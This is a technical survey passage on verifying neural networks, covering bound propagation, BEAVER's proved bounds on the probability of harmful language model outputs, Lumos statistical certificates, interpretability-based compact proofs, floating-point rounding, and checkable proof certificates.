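*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that methods based on bounds had scaled to networks with up to a million neurons, mostly for image robustness. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) test five language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The largest is about 500 times the size of VGGNet-16. The vision transformers are a fairer comparison because language models are also transformers, and the largest language model is about 900,000 times their size. The designers had also simplified these vision transformers to make them easier to verify.

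A sentence can't be changed by a small numerical amount, as an image can by 1/255. The sentence benchmark handles this by using a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. A box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases then becomes the input region for a small classifier. One of the two classifiers recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The proof covers the classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, and takes the language model's output as given. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

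*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bound propagation to part of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Its queries concern attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a transformer uses. In the second of the model's twelve layers, the method certified 47.9% of 480 queries drawn from five text samples, for perturbations of size 0.001. CROWN's older linear bounds certified 0.2%. These certificates cover the model's internal workings near those samples but not its output.

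### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its answers. If researchers understand the computation, they may be able to prove something about it without checking every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues test this idea on very small transformers that find the largest of K numbers.

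Suppose there are 64 possible numbers and each input contains K = 4 of them. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. If researchers have found that the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can instead check, for each pair of numbers and each possible final number, how much more the network attends to the larger number in the pair. This takes at most 64³ checks, or about 262,000. The proof must also check that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. Combining the worst cases gives a lower bound on accuracy, which will usually be below the true accuracy because the worst cases rarely occur together.

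*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of this verification, which Wu and colleagues and Jaburi and colleagues also use in later work. A program V(θ, E) takes the weights θ and the explanation E and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The explanation guides the proof but does not have to be trusted, because a sound verifier given a wrong explanation returns a weaker but still valid bound.

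Gross and colleagues found that understanding a network better led to shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound could be used to grade the explanation. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small parts of the weights that the explanation does not account for. If 100 of these errors each shift a result by up to 0.01 in unrelated directions, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 1.

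The networks had a single layer and lacked components that language models normally have. The part of the proof about how the network copies a number to the output was also hard to shorten significantly. A bound on accuracy allows some errors, so it is weaker than a safety property, which allows no violations.

### Bounds on what a language model outputs

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program picks one at random. In exact arithmetic, these probabilities are all above zero. Unless the program excludes unlikely tokens, the model can therefore produce any harmful response that exists. The claim that the model never gives a harmful response is then false for almost every prompt, so it is better to ask how probable such a response is.

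BEAVER calculates bounds on this probability for one prompt. It needs an oracle, a fixed program that accepts or rejects any complete response. The search starts with the empty response. At each step it takes the most probable sequence that it has not yet dealt with. If the sequence is a complete response, the oracle judges it. Otherwise one run of the model gives the probabilities of all its continuations. At any moment,

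- lower bound = total probability of the responses that the oracle has accepted
- upper bound = 1 − total probability of the responses that the oracle has rejected

For example, suppose the search has found accepted responses with a total probability of 0.63 and rejected ones with a total of 0.10. The probability of an acceptable response is then between 0.63 and 0.90, because the responses that make up the remaining 0.27 could be accepted or rejected. If the developer requires 0.95, the upper bound of 0.90 already proves that the prompt is risky. To prove a prompt safe, the search would have to raise the lower bound to 0.95.

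These bounds involve no sampling error. BEAVER can handle a model with 70 billion parameters because it only runs the model on particular texts, instead of analyzing a region of inputs as the VNN-COMP tools do. However, each result covers a single prompt, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

The user can stop the search once every remaining sequence has a probability of at most ε, a chosen tolerance. At any length, fewer than 1/ε sequences can have a probability above ε. For ε = 0.001 and responses of up to 100 tokens, the search therefore takes fewer than 100,000 runs of the model. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other method can reach the same tolerance with fewer runs. But the bounds may still be wide when the search stops. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰,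 so the search may stop before it resolves most long answers.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did with the same budget. These results depend on the oracle, which may be a trained classifier that makes mistakes.

Researchers use statistics to cover many prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for defining a distribution of prompts, such as random paths through a network of related harmful questions. A program draws prompts independently, counts the acceptable responses and calculates a confidence interval. If all of 100 responses are acceptable, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 96.4% to 100%. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate below one in a million would take about 3.7 million prompts without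 a failure.

Chaudhary and colleagues found that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe responses at least 90% of the time in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. They also combined their method with BEAVER and found, with 95% confidence, that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues report a similar combination and found, with 95% confidence, that for every model and task, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution were risky.

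These results are strong evidence of danger, but the same method would give weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker does not have to draw prompts from the stated distribution.

| Method | Tested on | Inputs that a result covers | Kind of result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bound propagation with splitting | Networks with up to 138 million parameters | Every input in a stated region | Proof or counterexample |
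| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | Early layers of GPT-2 | Small regions around five samples | Proof about attention |
| Compact proofs | One-layer transformers | All inputs of a toy task, weighted by a stated distribution | Proved lower bound on accuracy |
| BEAVER | Language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters | One prompt | Proved bounds on a probability |
| Lumos | Language and vision-language models, including a 4-billion-parameter model | A stated distribution of prompts | Bounds with 95% confidence |

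Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees possible for deployed language models, because proofs about the weights do not scale and companies keep their weights secret. This seems right at present for claims about many prompts, but BEAVER gives a stronger guarantee for a single prompt if the tester can obtain the model's full list of probabilities.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

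Many verifiers model networks as calculating with real numbers, but computers round. A proof that holds for the network's formula can therefore fail for the program that runs it. One example is the following network, where x is between 0.6 and 1 and the property to verify is g(x) ≥ 0.5.

g(x) = ReLU(x + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶

Over the real numbers, g(x) = x and the property holds. In the standard 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so x + 10¹⁶ rounds to 10¹⁶. The program therefore returns 0, which violates the property on every input in the region.

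Trained networks rarely have such extreme weights, but small rounding errors matter when a property holds by a narrow margin. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard published an example in 2020. A verifier had declared image classifiers robust around certain images, but Jia and Rinard searched near the limits of the permitted changes and found altered images that the classifiers got wrong when run.

The problem affects refutations too. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the same runs twice, the second time with a tolerance of one in a million. In the second scoring, SobolBox had 437 wrong answers instead of 55, and NNV had 19 instead of none.

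In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly within the input region and checked its output in one fixed software environment. A tool still earned full points for a counterexample that violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but that counterexample did not count against a tool that returned "holds". Two tools could therefore return opposite answers and both score. This rule is sensible for a competition, but an engineer who needs to know whether a particular controller is safe still has to find out which answer applies to the machine that will run it.

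A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds at each operation. In the example, rounding can shift the sum by up to 1, so the lower bound falls from 0.6 to −0.4 and the verifier correctly does not return "holds". PyRAT's developers describe the tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. The bounds must also cover every order in which the hardware might add the numbers, unless the engineers fix that order.

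### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier is a large program that rounds its results and may contain bugs. A proof-producing verifier returns a certificate with each "holds" result, and a much smaller program checks the certificate. For f(x) ≥ 0, the certificate could consist of the split at x = 1 and one line for each part.

- For x from 0 to 1, f(x) = x, which is at least 0.
- For x from 1 to 2, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

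For larger networks, a certificate can list linear inequalities for each part of the region, with multipliers that combine them into an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1. The checker confirms that the parts cover the whole region and checks the arithmetic using exact fractions. The certificate grows with the number of parts, so a proof that needed millions of splits can be very long.

Checking the certificate exposes bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but it doesn't establish that the program's output matches g. If the certificate describes the network in real numbers, a perfect checker will accept a proof that g(x) ≥ 0.5 even if rounding puts the program's output below 0.5. To rule that out, the axioms must describe the computer's rounded operations.

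Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require certificates for "holds" answers. Such a rule would have let the organisers check ACT's 200 results on the vision transformers directly, without waiting for another tool to find a counterexample.
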